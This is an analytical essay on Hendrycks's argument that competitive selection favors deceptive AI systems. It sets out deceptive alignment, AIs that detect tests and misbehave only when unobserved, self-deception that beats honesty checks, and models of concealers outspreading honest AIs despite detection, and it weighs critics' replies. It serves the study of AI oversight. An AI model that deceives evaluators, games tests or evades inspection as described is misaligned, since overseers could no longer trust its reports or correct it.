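# Dan Hendrycks's argument that selection favors deceptive AIs

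## The paper and its Darwinian framing

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is a 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI. Hendrycks argues that competition among companies, militaries and users acts on AI systems roughly as natural selection acts on organisms, and that the systems that spread most widely will tend to advance themselves at people's expense. One trait he expects to spread is deception, meaning behavior that selection favors because it gives overseers or users a false picture. People keep, copy and imitate the AIs that look safe and useful to them, so AIs that only appear that way can spread too.

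Hendrycks posted the paper as a sole-author preprint in March 2023 and last revised it that July. He wrote it for a wide audience, illustrating the argument with web browsers, lions and the folk hero John Henry, and putting the exact conditions for natural selection and the comparison with earlier work in an appendix. He tells readers that they can skip from the main argument to the conclusion. Readers who do so miss his reply to people who expect AIs to turn out altruistic and his survey of remedies. They also miss most of his discussion of deception, the longest part of which is in that survey.

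### The argument in outline

The main argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. It can produce altruism in limited circumstances, but AI development does not supply them.
3. So the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks states his conclusion with varying confidence. When he first sets out the argument, he concludes only that evolutionary forces "could" make the most influential AIs selfish. By the paper's last pages, he writes that AIs "will likely" be selfish. He goes furthest in the slides for a lecture in his course on machine-learning safety, also titled *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he claims that advanced AIs will be selfish because natural selection will dominate. A premise about what *may* dominate does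 not support a conclusion that strong. The argument also needs a premise about how intense the selection will be.

Hendrycks argues that selection will be intense if AIs change quickly, if there are many different ones, and if economic or international competition among their makers is fierce. He thinks all of this is plausible, but it is a forecast about an industry and doesn't follow from any theorem of evolutionary biology. There is also a dispute about whether the process counts as natural selection while people are doing the choosing.

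To support his premise about selfishness, Hendrycks considers how biologists explain cooperation and asks whether each explanation would protect humans. Reciprocity, as when vampire bats feed hungry groupmates, needs a partner with something to give back, and much more capable AIs would gain about as much from us as we gain from ravens. Kin selection, which explains why sterile worker ants serve a queen, favors those who carry similar information, so it would make AIs generous to one another. Group selection rewards cooperation within a group, but such a group can be hostile to outsiders, as chimpanzees are. These replies are strongest for AIs that no longer need people. They are much weaker for AIs whose survival depends on customers and engineers, and the argument about deception begins with AIs of that kind.

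### The Lewontin conditions

The claim that selection applies to AI rests on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin formulated in 1970. Natural selection occurs in any population that has variation (individuals differ), retention (later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants propagate more than others). These conditions don't involve genes, and neither does the Price equation, a formula for the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next, based on how the trait covaries with fitness. Hendrycks relies on this generality to extend natural selection to AI.

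Hendrycks thinks variation is easy to establish. He expects many agents that improve gradually, whereas some earlier writers imagined a single AI that leaps overnight from modest ability to near omnipotence. A bank, an army and a private person want different things from an AI and will adapt a common model accordingly. An ensemble of systems also usually outperforms any one of its members.

Hendrycks argues that retention requires only that each version resemble the last, so AIs can meet this condition without having parents. Reproduction is one of many ways to produce that resemblance. A developer can copy a model or fine-tune last year's version, and a new system can learn by imitating an old one. Even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Google's Chrome took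 users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft then moved to Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Chrome's design spread to a rival's product without any reproduction. He also argues that retention continues even when progress is very rapid. If AIs change beyond recognition within a year, they do so through many small steps, and each version is still similar to the one before it.

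An AI's fitness is how widely people or other systems copy it, imitate it or keep it in use, compared with its rivals. Hendrycks compares this to how well a product does. A supplier keeps improving a product that sells, and competitors borrow its features, as they did with TikTok's short clips. Accuracy, speed and low cost should all raise an AI's fitness, and being difficult to switch off might too.

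In the appendix, Hendrycks restates the conditions more strictly, following the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. This version is more useful because it sets out what must hold for a particular trait to evolve. The population must vary in that trait. The trait must covary with how much information individuals leave behind, and must be part of the cause. The variation must also persist into later versions.

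For selection to favor deception, some AIs must deceive more than others, they must spread further partly because they deceive, and their successors must also deceive. A general resemblance between AI systems and their predecessors doesn't satisfy the last condition, because a new model might inherit an older one's skill at programming but not its habit of flattering the user. Hendrycks suggests that bad traits could survive because AIs that imitate earlier AIs may pick up selfish behavior along with everything else. This is possible, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

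Lewontin's conditions are also easy to meet. Hendrycks lists ten kinds of thing that satisfy them, including legal systems, musical genres and car designs. He does not consider car designs a threat because they are not agents, and he adds that many other evolving things cannot exist without humans. That is reasonable, but it means that the danger comes from facts about agents and about which of their traits selection favors. Meeting the conditions shows that some selection is occurring, but not what it selects for.

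### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense from evolutionary biology, in which a selfish individual tends to spread its own information at the expense of others. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, which mistake them for their own and raise the chicks. The cuckoo uses the time it saves to find more food and lay more eggs. This behavior spread because cuckoos that did it left more descendants, without any plan to deceive.

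Hendrycks often repeats that AIs, too, can be selfish without intention, malice or awareness. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless has behaved selfishly in his sense, even if it doesn't know what a person is. An AI also behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build systems that perform better but happen to be harder to inspect, because this reduces human oversight.

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness counts the spread of information and ignores welfare, so it oddly includes some altruists. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual but selfish as a carrier of information, because the hive it saves is full of its relatives. By the same reasoning, Hendrycks calls AIs selfish if they are generous to other AIs and indifferent to humans.

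This notion of selfishness is very broad. If selfish behavior is behavior that spreads one's own information, and fitness is how widely that information spreads, then the claim that selection favors the selfish is close to true by definition. The clause about the expense of others gives the claim its content. A translation program that wins users by translating well also spreads its information, and its users are better off. To reach an alarming conclusion, Hendrycks has to show that harmful ways of spreading information will beat harmless ones, and deception is one of the main harmful ways he proposes.

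### Where deception enters

In Hendrycks's paper, deception is one of the traits that raise an AI's fitness, because being useful to the user and only *appearing* useful both get a product adopted. He lists these first and second among the features that might evolve repeatedly in AIs, as eyes and teeth have in animals.

If Hendrycks is right, deception also prevents developers from simply selecting against an AI's other bad traits. Training rewards and penalizes the behavior that people can observe, so if developers notice selfish tendencies and try to train them away, an AI that behaves well under observation keeps whatever other tendencies it has.

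An AI can deceive without scheming. In the lecture slides, Hendrycks separates four levels of deception. Selection can favor any of them, and only the third requires anything like a plan. The first is ingrained, like camouflage. The second comes from trial and error, as when a parent bird feigns injury to draw a predator away from its young. The third requires some grasp of what others believe, as when a chimpanzee misleads its companions about where the food is. The fourth is self-deception, in which an individual hides the truth from itself and so hides it better from others.

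### The older account of deceptive alignment

Researchers had worried about deceptive AIs well before 2023, but the standard account centered on the chimpanzee's kind of deception. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues considered a neural network that has itself become an optimizer, meaning that it searches for actions that score well on an internal objective. That objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things. Another possibility is deceptive alignment, in which the AI works out what its training rewards and behaves accordingly for now so that it can pursue its other goal later.

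Their toy example shows why an agent might deceive its developers. The agent moves around a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as it can. There are five rounds, and the developers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B during training, they change its objective to reaching A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it can reach B in all three remaining rounds, so it does best by pretending to share the training objective.

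Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for this kind of deception. The AI's objective must extend beyond the next adjustment to its parameters, it must understand that training is selecting it for some purpose, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. They treated whether such a system is possible and whether it is likely as separate questions.

Hendrycks contrasts his view with this tradition in a two-column table in appendix A.1. In what he calls the "unreliable training" view, a single system in a leading laboratory acquires a bad goal, intends to disempower humanity and suddenly does so. In his own view, many AIs compete, behave selfishly with or without intent, and gradually weaken human control. He objects that the older accounts depend on something going wrong in training. He thinks selection can create the risk without such an accident, so the risk becomes a question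 of degree.

The table is unfair to Hubinger and colleagues in particular. They discuss a scenario in which many AI systems fail together, and in their grid example, once the agent has its goal, deception is its best available strategy, not a random failure. Hendrycks does not reject their idea, and he lists a deceptively aligned AI as an example of selfish behavior.

The two accounts differ mainly in where selection happens. Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with the training of one network, and they compare training to biological evolution only as an analogy, which they do not expect to survive close scrutiny. Hendrycks means evolution literally, and locates it in a whole population of systems that people train, release, copy and abandon. A researcher would therefore test the older account by looking for a hidden goal inside a particular model, and Hendrycks's by following a population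 over several generations to see whether deceptive behavior becomes more common.

### Later versions

Hendrycks restated the argument twice in 2023 for general readers. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, written for *TIME* magazine, Hendrycks (2023) imagined a chief executive who hands one task after another to an AI assistant until the executive's own role is nominal. The essay keeps the Lewontin conditions and the idea of selfishness without malice or sentience. It mostly drops deception, which appears only in a comparison with businesses that profit from misleading regulators.

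Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) repeat the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, whose section on evolutionary pressures draws heavily on the original paper. They compare an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has an advantage because it has more options. They add that AIs that can get past safety measures unnoticed may be the best at the tasks we give them, and may become widespread for that reason. The original paper's executive summary already contained this idea, but the later version is clearer.

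Hendrycks has not revised the paper since July 2023. In his newest related work, *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) asks what an AI has reason to care about, given that it can be copied, paused or merged. He argues that it should weigh the wellbeing of others by how much of its own identity they carry. A long and unique history with particular people would then make their flourishing part of the AI's self-interest. In a summary of its research, CAIS (2026) drew the practical lesson that personalization is a safety property and that safety cannot rest on control alone.

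Shared history bears on the 2023 argument's point about kin selection. Hendrycks wrote then that humans and AIs have too little information in common for AIs to gain by preserving us, and shared history is a way to create more. But explaining what an AI has reason to want does not show which AIs will spread. An AI attached to its users would still have to compete with rivals that only seem attached.

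## How selection could favor deceptive AIs

An AI that only seems helpful can beat one that really is helpful if the people choosing between them can't tell the difference. Hendrycks's argument about deception starts from this limit on what people can observe. He never sets the argument out in one place, but its parts fit together in four steps: people reward AIs for how they appear, testing favors AIs that pass, people can't punish what they don't detect, and even a check on an AI's honesty can fail.

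### People reward what they can observe

Developers train AIs partly by rewarding answers that people think are true and penalizing answers they think are false. Hendrycks points out that when an AI knows more than those people, the most rewarded answer may be a falsehood they already believe. He expects this to teach AIs to flatter people and leave out important but inconvenient facts. An AI similarly benefits after release when customers overestimate what it has done for them.

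An AI that merely appears useful spreads as well as one that is useful only when results are slow to appear or hard to check. Someone who asks an AI to repair a program soon finds out whether the program runs, but someone who asks for a retirement plan may wait twenty years to see how it turns out, and may never learn what better advice would have earned. Hendrycks doesn't draw this distinction, though it matters less as people give AIs more work that they cannot check themselves.

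### A test rewards passing the test

Hendrycks argues that when developers test an AI instead of trusting their impressions, they reward whatever passes the test. His main example is Volkswagen. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in some of the company's diesel cars detected when an emissions test was under way and turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

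Hendrycks thinks an AI could likewise learn to recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Making the test harder would not help, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could still behave as the testers want. He also describes a failure without deception, in which an AI with only slight selfish tendencies might pass its tests honestly, then become more selfish after release because selfishness helps it achieve its other goals.

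The Volkswagen case shows that cheating can defeat a test for years. It is a weaker example of selection, since engineers wrote the cheating software on purpose and it ended badly for the company. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet reported that researchers at West Virginia University, working with a nongovernmental organization, raised questions about the cars' emissions. Regulators then found the software. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, and the EPA added screening for such software to its routine checks. Whether the deception was profitable depends on how much the company earned from it before anyone noticed. Whether deception benefits an AI likewise depends on what the AI gains before anyone notices.

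### Punishment leaves hidden tendencies in place

Human societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations, yet both persist. Hendrycks takes his explanation from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who wrote that people with predatory inclinations usually control them when they would be caught, act on them when they can get away with it, and pass them on to their children. In Boehm's words, their "poison sacs remain intact." Punishment responds to behavior, so it cannot eliminate a tendency that stays hidden. An AI that understands its situation and can adjust its behavior could escape punishment in the same way.

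Hendrycks then goes further than Boehm's evidence. He supposes that at first only a few AIs in a large population will be able to hide their intentions. He argues that people will be less likely to turn those few off, because they seem harmless, and so "the deceptive trait will tend to become more common over time." Predatory humans are evidence that a hidden trait can survive punishment but not that it becomes more common, and after all those generations most people are not predators.

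### Honesty checks and self-deception

If behavior can mislead, developers might look at what an AI believes. Hendrycks imagines an AI that asserts only what it believes, and he assumes for the sake of argument that developers can read its beliefs reliably. They could then uncover a deceptive plan by asking the AI about it.

His objection comes from the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) summarizes the mechanism. Deliberate lying takes mental effort, which shows in signs such as nervousness. People who believe their own falsehoods avoid that effort, and others may punish them less because the deception looks accidental. By analogy, an AI that sincerely believed a dangerous plan was safe could pass an honesty check and still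 mislead people.

The evidence for this step is thin. Hendrycks cites a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field. The survey shows that academics overrate themselves, but not that they fool anyone else by doing so. McNally and Jackson treat Trivers's idea as a hypothesis that needs more research.

There is also a tension with the earlier steps. An AI that really believes a dangerous plan is safe has no reason to hide the plan during testing, so ordinary tests have a fair chance of exposing it. An AI that misbehaves only when unobserved must somehow register whether anyone is observing it. It might do so by reflex, without anything an honesty check would count as a belief, but the reflex would still be in the network, where other methods might find it.

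### The proposed countermeasures

Hendrycks discusses three safeguards besides honesty checks. An artificial conscience is a separate module that assesses each action an AI is considering and blocks the immoral ones. It works even when nobody is watching, as long as the AI cannot disable it. Transparency research aims to explain how a network produces its behavior, which might reveal a deceptive plan, although networks may be too complex for people to understand. Automated inspection uses other neural networks to search a network for unwanted functions.

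The idea of a conscience also comes from Boehm, who thought that humans evolved one because it steered them away from actions that others would punish. So the history of punishment that left some people with hidden predatory tendencies also gave people a conscience that restrains them when no one is watching. Hendrycks doesn't mention this, but it counts against the view that human evolution simply favored concealment.

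Hendrycks concludes that AIs need internal safeguards, because training can't remove behavior that nobody sees, but that these safeguards aren't enough, because selection also acts on the AIs that have them. An inspection tool is another test, and people will keep copying any deceptive AIs it misses. Competition makes the problem worse because a developer who removes selfish traits may end up with a less competitive AI while others build more selfish ones. Hendrycks therefore wants several imperfect layers of protection, including regulation.

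### A worked example

Does the deceptive trait become more common over time? The Price equation offers a way to check. Hendrycks mentions the equation but doesn't calculate anything with it. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as the sum of two terms. One measures how a trait covaries with fitness, and the other measures how the trait changes between individuals and their successors. If AIs copy faithfully, the second term is zero, which leaves:

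Δp = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 for an AI that has the trait and 0 for one that lacks it, and p is the share of the population that has it. An AI's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness.

Suppose that of 1,000 AIs, 900 are honest, 90 misbehave openly, and 10 are concealers, which misbehave only when unobserved. Developers test them all and remove the 90 open misbehavers, and each remaining AI leaves one copy. An AI's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, and z is 1 for concealers and 0 for other AIs. Average fitness is 0.91. The covariance of w and z is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.01 − (0.91 × 0.01) = 0.0009. Dividing this by average fitness gives a rise of about 0.001 in the concealers' share, from 1% to 1.1%.

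Once testing has removed the AIs that misbehave openly, further rounds don't change the share of deceptive AIs. Honest and deceptive AIs both pass the test, so they have the same fitness, and the covariance between deception and fitness is zero. Hendrycks is right that people are less likely to turn off an AI that conceals its misbehavior, but only compared with one that misbehaves openly.

The result changes if hidden misbehavior helps AIs get copied. Suppose concealers get 10% more copies than honest AIs in each generation. If they start with one for every 90 honest AIs, they outnumber the honest AIs after 48 generations. At two releases a year, that would take 24 years. Hendrycks expects much shorter generations, perhaps several within minutes, once AIs build their own successors.

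Overseers can cancel the advantage of hidden misbehavior by detecting it. If AIs that hide misbehavior produce a fraction *a* more copies than honest AIs, and overseers remove a fraction *d* of them in each generation, they gain on honest AIs only when (1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) is greater than 1. When *a* is 10%, the advantage disappears once overseers catch 9.1% of them per generation. The table shows how both results depend on *a*.

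| Extra copies per generation | Generations until concealers outnumber honest AIs, without detection | Detection rate that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 453 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 48 | 9.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 33.3% |

These modest-looking detection rates assume that every concealer is equally easy to catch. If one of the ten concealers and all its copies are undetectable, and overseers catch 20% of the others in each generation, the other nine lineages die out. But the undetectable lineage outnumbers the honest AIs after 72 generations, so detection only delays this outcome. This possibility is the best reason to share Hendrycks's doubts about inspection.

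Copying can also help the overseers, because identical AIs share the same hidden behavior and a developer who catches one copy can withdraw them all. Similarly, a single investigation exposed Volkswagen's software in hundreds of thousands of cars.

The assumption of faithful copying also matters, because developers may retrain a misbehaving AI instead of deleting it. If retraining made 81 of the 90 open misbehavers honest and taught the other nine to hide their misbehavior, the concealers' share would rise to 1.9% in one round. That rise would come from the second term of the Price equation, which is zero when copying is faithful. In this example, a small flaw in training spreads deception more than the selective advantage of passing a test does.

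### What happens as deception spreads

A payoff that stays at 10% for 48 generations is a favorable assumption for the concealers. McNally and Jackson, whom Hendrycks cites for the claim that evolution favors deception, modeled a similar contest. Their cooperators try to help only partners who cooperate, their honest defectors never help, and their deceivers never help but hide it, which lowers their payoff. In one of their examples, receiving help adds 1.5 to a player's payoff and giving it subtracts 0.5, so two cooperators each earn 1.0. Cooperators also help a fifth of the defectors they recognize, by mistake. Deceivers who escape recognition 80% of the time earn 1.26 among cooperators, before subtracting the effect of hiding. At 50% they earn 0.9, which is less than cooperators earn together even if hiding subtracts nothing.

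In this model, deceivers can persist only if hiding works less well as it becomes more common. Otherwise, once they have replaced the cooperators, they have nobody left to exploit, and honest defectors, who don't spend resources on hiding, replace them. McNally and Jackson also compared 24 primate species and found more reports of deception in those that cooperate in more ways, though they warn that almost all the reports are anecdotes.

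Something similar could happen with AIs. As hidden misbehavior spreads, people will come across it more often and check more carefully. But this will limit deception only if the checks are good enough. In *The evolution of deception* (2021), Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents who could pay into a common fund or take from it without paying. When agents could punish only open freeloaders, those who hid their freeloading averaged about 29% of the population. Adding separate investigators still left their share above 20%. It fell to about 6% when the same agents both punished open freeloading and investigated the hidden kind, but only if agents always copied the more successful strategy. With slightly weaker imitation, the share was about 20%. Deceivers with the greatest possible skill won even against these investigators.

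### Where the payoff comes from

For deception to spread, deceptive AIs must therefore pass tests and also benefit more from hidden misbehavior than from honesty, by more than they lose from being detected. Hendrycks argues for this advantage in some parts of the paper and assumes it in others.

Hendrycks makes this argument in a fictional scenario near the beginning of the paper, where he compares an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught, a comparison he later repeated. The second AI may seldom use its extra options, but it does better when it uses them. People would then copy it because, as he notes in the executive summary, they can see whether an AI achieves its goals but not how.

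This is a reasonable argument, but it matters whom the AI deceives. An owner may profit from keeping an AI that misleads regulators, but has no such motive to keep one that misleads the owner unless its shortcuts also produce better visible results. More options also help only an agent that uses them well. An agent that misjudges its chance of getting caught might do better with a strict rule against deception.

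Hendrycks predicts that the deceptive trait will become more common, but he assumes that deception gives AIs an advantage. He explains why AIs that conceal their misbehavior outlast those that misbehave openly, but not why they should outcompete honest ones. His remarks about how people judge AIs suggest a possible reason. An honest AI that admits a mistake may look worse than one that keeps quiet. If tests wrongly rejected 10% of honest AIs in each generation and never rejected a concealer, concealers would outnumber honest AIs after 43 generations, even if they never benefited from their misbehavior.

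Harris explicitly assumes that deception can increase an AI's fitness. In his model, AIs design their successors, and people decide which AIs receive computing resources. An AI's fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and a contribution from deception, and AIs pass on the two traits independently. Harris also assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. He proves that the population then approaches the highest reachable value of both contributions. The proof does not explain why deception would increase fitness, because that is one of its assumptions. If deception reduced fitness and honest designs were available, the same theorem would imply that selection favors honesty.

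Harris suggests that developers choose which AIs to copy by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, so that AIs gain nothing by impressing human judges. He accepts that AIs might still find ways to exploit the criteria. Volkswagen's cars passed an objective test, which measured exhaust gases and not anyone's opinion of the car. Objective tests may remove the reward for flattery, but an AI that can recognize a test can still behave differently afterward.

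## Whether AI development resembles natural selection

Companies decide which AIs to build and withdraw, and customers decide which to use, whereas in nature nobody decides which organisms leave descendants. Hendrycks's critics argue that these choices make AI development too unlike natural selection to support his predictions. The objection is a serious problem for his claim that AIs will become selfish, but less of a problem for his claim about deception, because people can choose only by what they observe, and a deceptive AI may appear honest.

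### Copying the AIs that please us

The economist Tyler Cowen made an early version of the objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution in 2023. He complained that Hendrycks had reached an extreme conclusion by verbal argument alone, although biology and economics are full of formal models. Cowen wanted a model in which people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and can discipline AIs through contracts. He doesn't look for ruthlessness when he hires research assistants, and he doubted that most people would want it in an AI.

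The complaint about modeling is fair, because Hendrycks's latest revision still has no model of how people choose among AIs. Cowen also found its evidence on incentives anecdotal. That evidence includes a story about a dog that pushed children into the Seine to rescue them, and one about cobras in India that Cowen thinks is probably false. Harris's later model doesn't settle whether selection favors deception, because it assumes that deception is advantageous.

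Cowen's first feature is less reassuring than he suggests, because Hendrycks already expects AIs to evolve to please us and counts this among the dangers. His appendix's examples of selfish behavior include an AI that charms its users, one that imitates a dead relative and one that begs not to be turned off. People will grow attached to such AIs and protect them. In a model built to Cowen's specification, selection would favor honest AIs only if people were more pleased by honesty than by a good imitation of it.

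Contracts have a similar limit. Principal-agent theory in economics covers employers who cannot observe how hard someone works and so pay for results. Cowen notes that paying for results might get the best possible outcome from AIs that are indifferent to risk. Risk-averse AIs would shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work, and if AIs shirked altogether, we might stop investing in them.

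Suppose careful work takes an AI 3 units of effort and passes inspection 90% of the time, while faked work takes no effort and passes 60% of the time. Careful work is the better choice if the bonus for passing is worth more than 10 units. If fakes pass 85% of the time, the bonus must exceed 60, and if they pass as often as careful work does, no bonus is large enough. Contracts therefore help most where people can already tell good work from bad, and they work only with AIs that want what the contract offers.

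### Domesticated AIs

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise the most detailed objection, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that we learn little from this because very different processes meet them.

Boudry and Friederich sort these processes using an idea from Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose strict version of the conditions Hendrycks adopts. Godfrey-Smith places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy, whether small changes in design make small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. The clearest cases of natural selection are close together in this space. Empires are far from them because a successful empire grows without producing offspring. Most computer viruses are also far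 from them because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are far from the clearest cases of natural selection. Companies borrow features from their rivals, so lines of descent mix. Engineers sometimes replace a whole design at once, whereas organisms change in small steps. Above all, people use foresight when they propose new variants and choose among them. Borrowing does little to protect us from deception, since it can carry a deceptive trait from one company's systems to another's. Wholesale redesign protects us better, because a deceptive AI's successor may not resemble it.

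Boudry and Friederich focus mainly on who does the selecting. Lewontin's conditions can be met whether a breeder chooses which animals reproduce or no one does. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks shows only that AI development meets these conditions, yet predicts selfishness because selection tends to produce it when no one is choosing.

Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, since dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many offspring they leave. But it has made many dogs meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. Breeders have selected for these traits, and people often kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, so the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

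Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated while people control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this criterion, since most choose their own mates. Present AIs are domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Biologists disagree about the criterion. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions than human control. But the useful question about AI is still whether people control its copying, whatever we call that control.

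Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous, as they would be if a military bred them to be lethal. But Boudry (2025) argues in *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the joint paper, that even hostile states have no use for AIs that turn against their makers.

### Hendrycks's reason for ignoring the distinction

Hendrycks explains in his appendix why he doesn't separate artificial selection from natural selection. He argues that people who are nominally in control often have little choice. If a company selects AIs to keep up with its rivals, competition has in effect determined the choice, so he regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He adds that people cannot easily withdraw an AI once they depend on it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one.

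Competition limits the choices AI developers can make, but that alone doesn't show which traits will win. A dog breeder who has to sell puppies to stay in business also faces competition, and breeds friendly dogs because families buy them. If customers want honest AIs and can recognize them, competition will push developers toward honesty.

Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as industries where competition did not undermine safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

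Failures in aviation and nuclear power are hard to hide. A plane crash is public, and engineers know most of the ways a reactor core can melt. But Volkswagen's customers could not see what their cars emitted, and competition did not stop the company from cheating. Aviation and nuclear power therefore support Boudry and Friederich's argument about dangers that people can observe. Whether the two examples also apply to deception depends on how well people can detect it.

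Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has so many uses and its developers don't understand its inner workings. They answer that breeders managed without genetics for thousands of years. They also mention that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. Those breeders selected with foresight, but they didn't anticipate a harmful trait they couldn't see.

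### What breeders can see

In a passage of *On the Origin of Species* that Boudry and Friederich quote, Darwin wrote that in breeding "man can act only on external and visible characters," while natural selection acts on appearances only so far as they are useful. They quote him to show how he led readers from breeding to natural selection, but his remark also suggests that domestication is where we should expect deception of overseers.

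Breeders select dogs for friendly behavior, and this has mostly produced dogs that really are friendly, because a dog can't work out what the breeder is checking and fake it. An AI that can tell when people are testing it might fake friendliness. Feral AIs would have less reason to do this because they would have no customers to please, but they would still benefit from hiding from anyone trying to delete them.

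If AI development is like domestication, there is much less reason to expect selfish AIs, but no less reason to expect deceptive ones. If people reward AIs for appearing honest, foresight won't help unless they also find ways to check whether the AIs are honest.

### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

Boudry and Friederich respond separately to the claim about deception. They agree that an AI that is already somewhat selfish and has situational awareness, meaning that it understands what it is and how people trained it, would probably hide its selfishness and so subvert its own domestication. But it would need the selfish motive first, and Hendrycks was supposed to explain where selfish motives come from. They say that assuming these motives threatens to make his argument circular.

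Boudry and Friederich add that a Darwinian explanation requires selfishness to build up gradually over many generations. Each AI would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without its designers ever selecting effectively against the trend. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They set aside catastrophes in which an AI deceives people without such a build-up, on the grounds that natural selection would not be the cause.

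The charge of circularity is correct for deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides a goal it already has. When Hendrycks discusses the limits of artificial selection, he begins by assuming that an agent has some selfish traits. But the charge doesn't apply to the deception without motives that he also describes, such as the cuckoo's.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe an example of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, kept a population of small programs that copied themselves with mutations. He wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster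 than its parent.

Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise, because the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs that the test environment always supplied. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by luck and copied faster afterward. He finally stopped them by tracking how fast they copied in the main environment.

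These programs had no motives to hide and didn't know anyone was testing them, yet selection alone produced behavior that misled Ofria, even after his first countermeasure. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that the same thing will happen to AIs. Ofria controlled only part of the selection. He removed some programs, but the rest copied themselves, so faster copying was always an advantage. AIs that people copy have no such built-in advantage.

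The demand for a gradual build-up is also too strong. Selection can make an existing trait more common without making it stronger, even though evolution needs many small steps to build something as complex as an eye. If a flaw in training produced a few AIs that already hid their misbehavior well, and people copied those more than others, deception would spread by natural selection in Lewontin's sense, even if no AI were more deceptive than its predecessor. Boudry and Friederich are more convincing when they expect designers to respond, although the AIs that hide their misbehavior best might survive the response.

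### The 2026 exchange

The debate resumed in April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that human control. This distinction is similar to the one between domesticated and feral AIs.

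Boudry answered in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette, then with *Domesticated, not feral*, a letter to PNAS. The two sides disagree about how safe breeding is. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in its press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that breeding made animals easier to control, but selecting AIs for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and more likely to do it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of the Quillette essay that responds to the biologists point by point, Boudry replies that chess computers have surpassed every grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess computer's skill is confined to chess, so it doesn't help the computer predict what its programmers will check, whereas the general abilities that developers now select for might help an AI do so.

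Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich imagine a single breeder. Anyone can copy and modify an AI whose developer has published its parameters, so many people shape which versions spread, and this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." Boudry answers that most domestication also involved many breeders. Thousands of farmers, often without planning it, produced the crops of the Middle Ages. He thinks a variety of breeders makes AIs less likely to all evolve in one direction.

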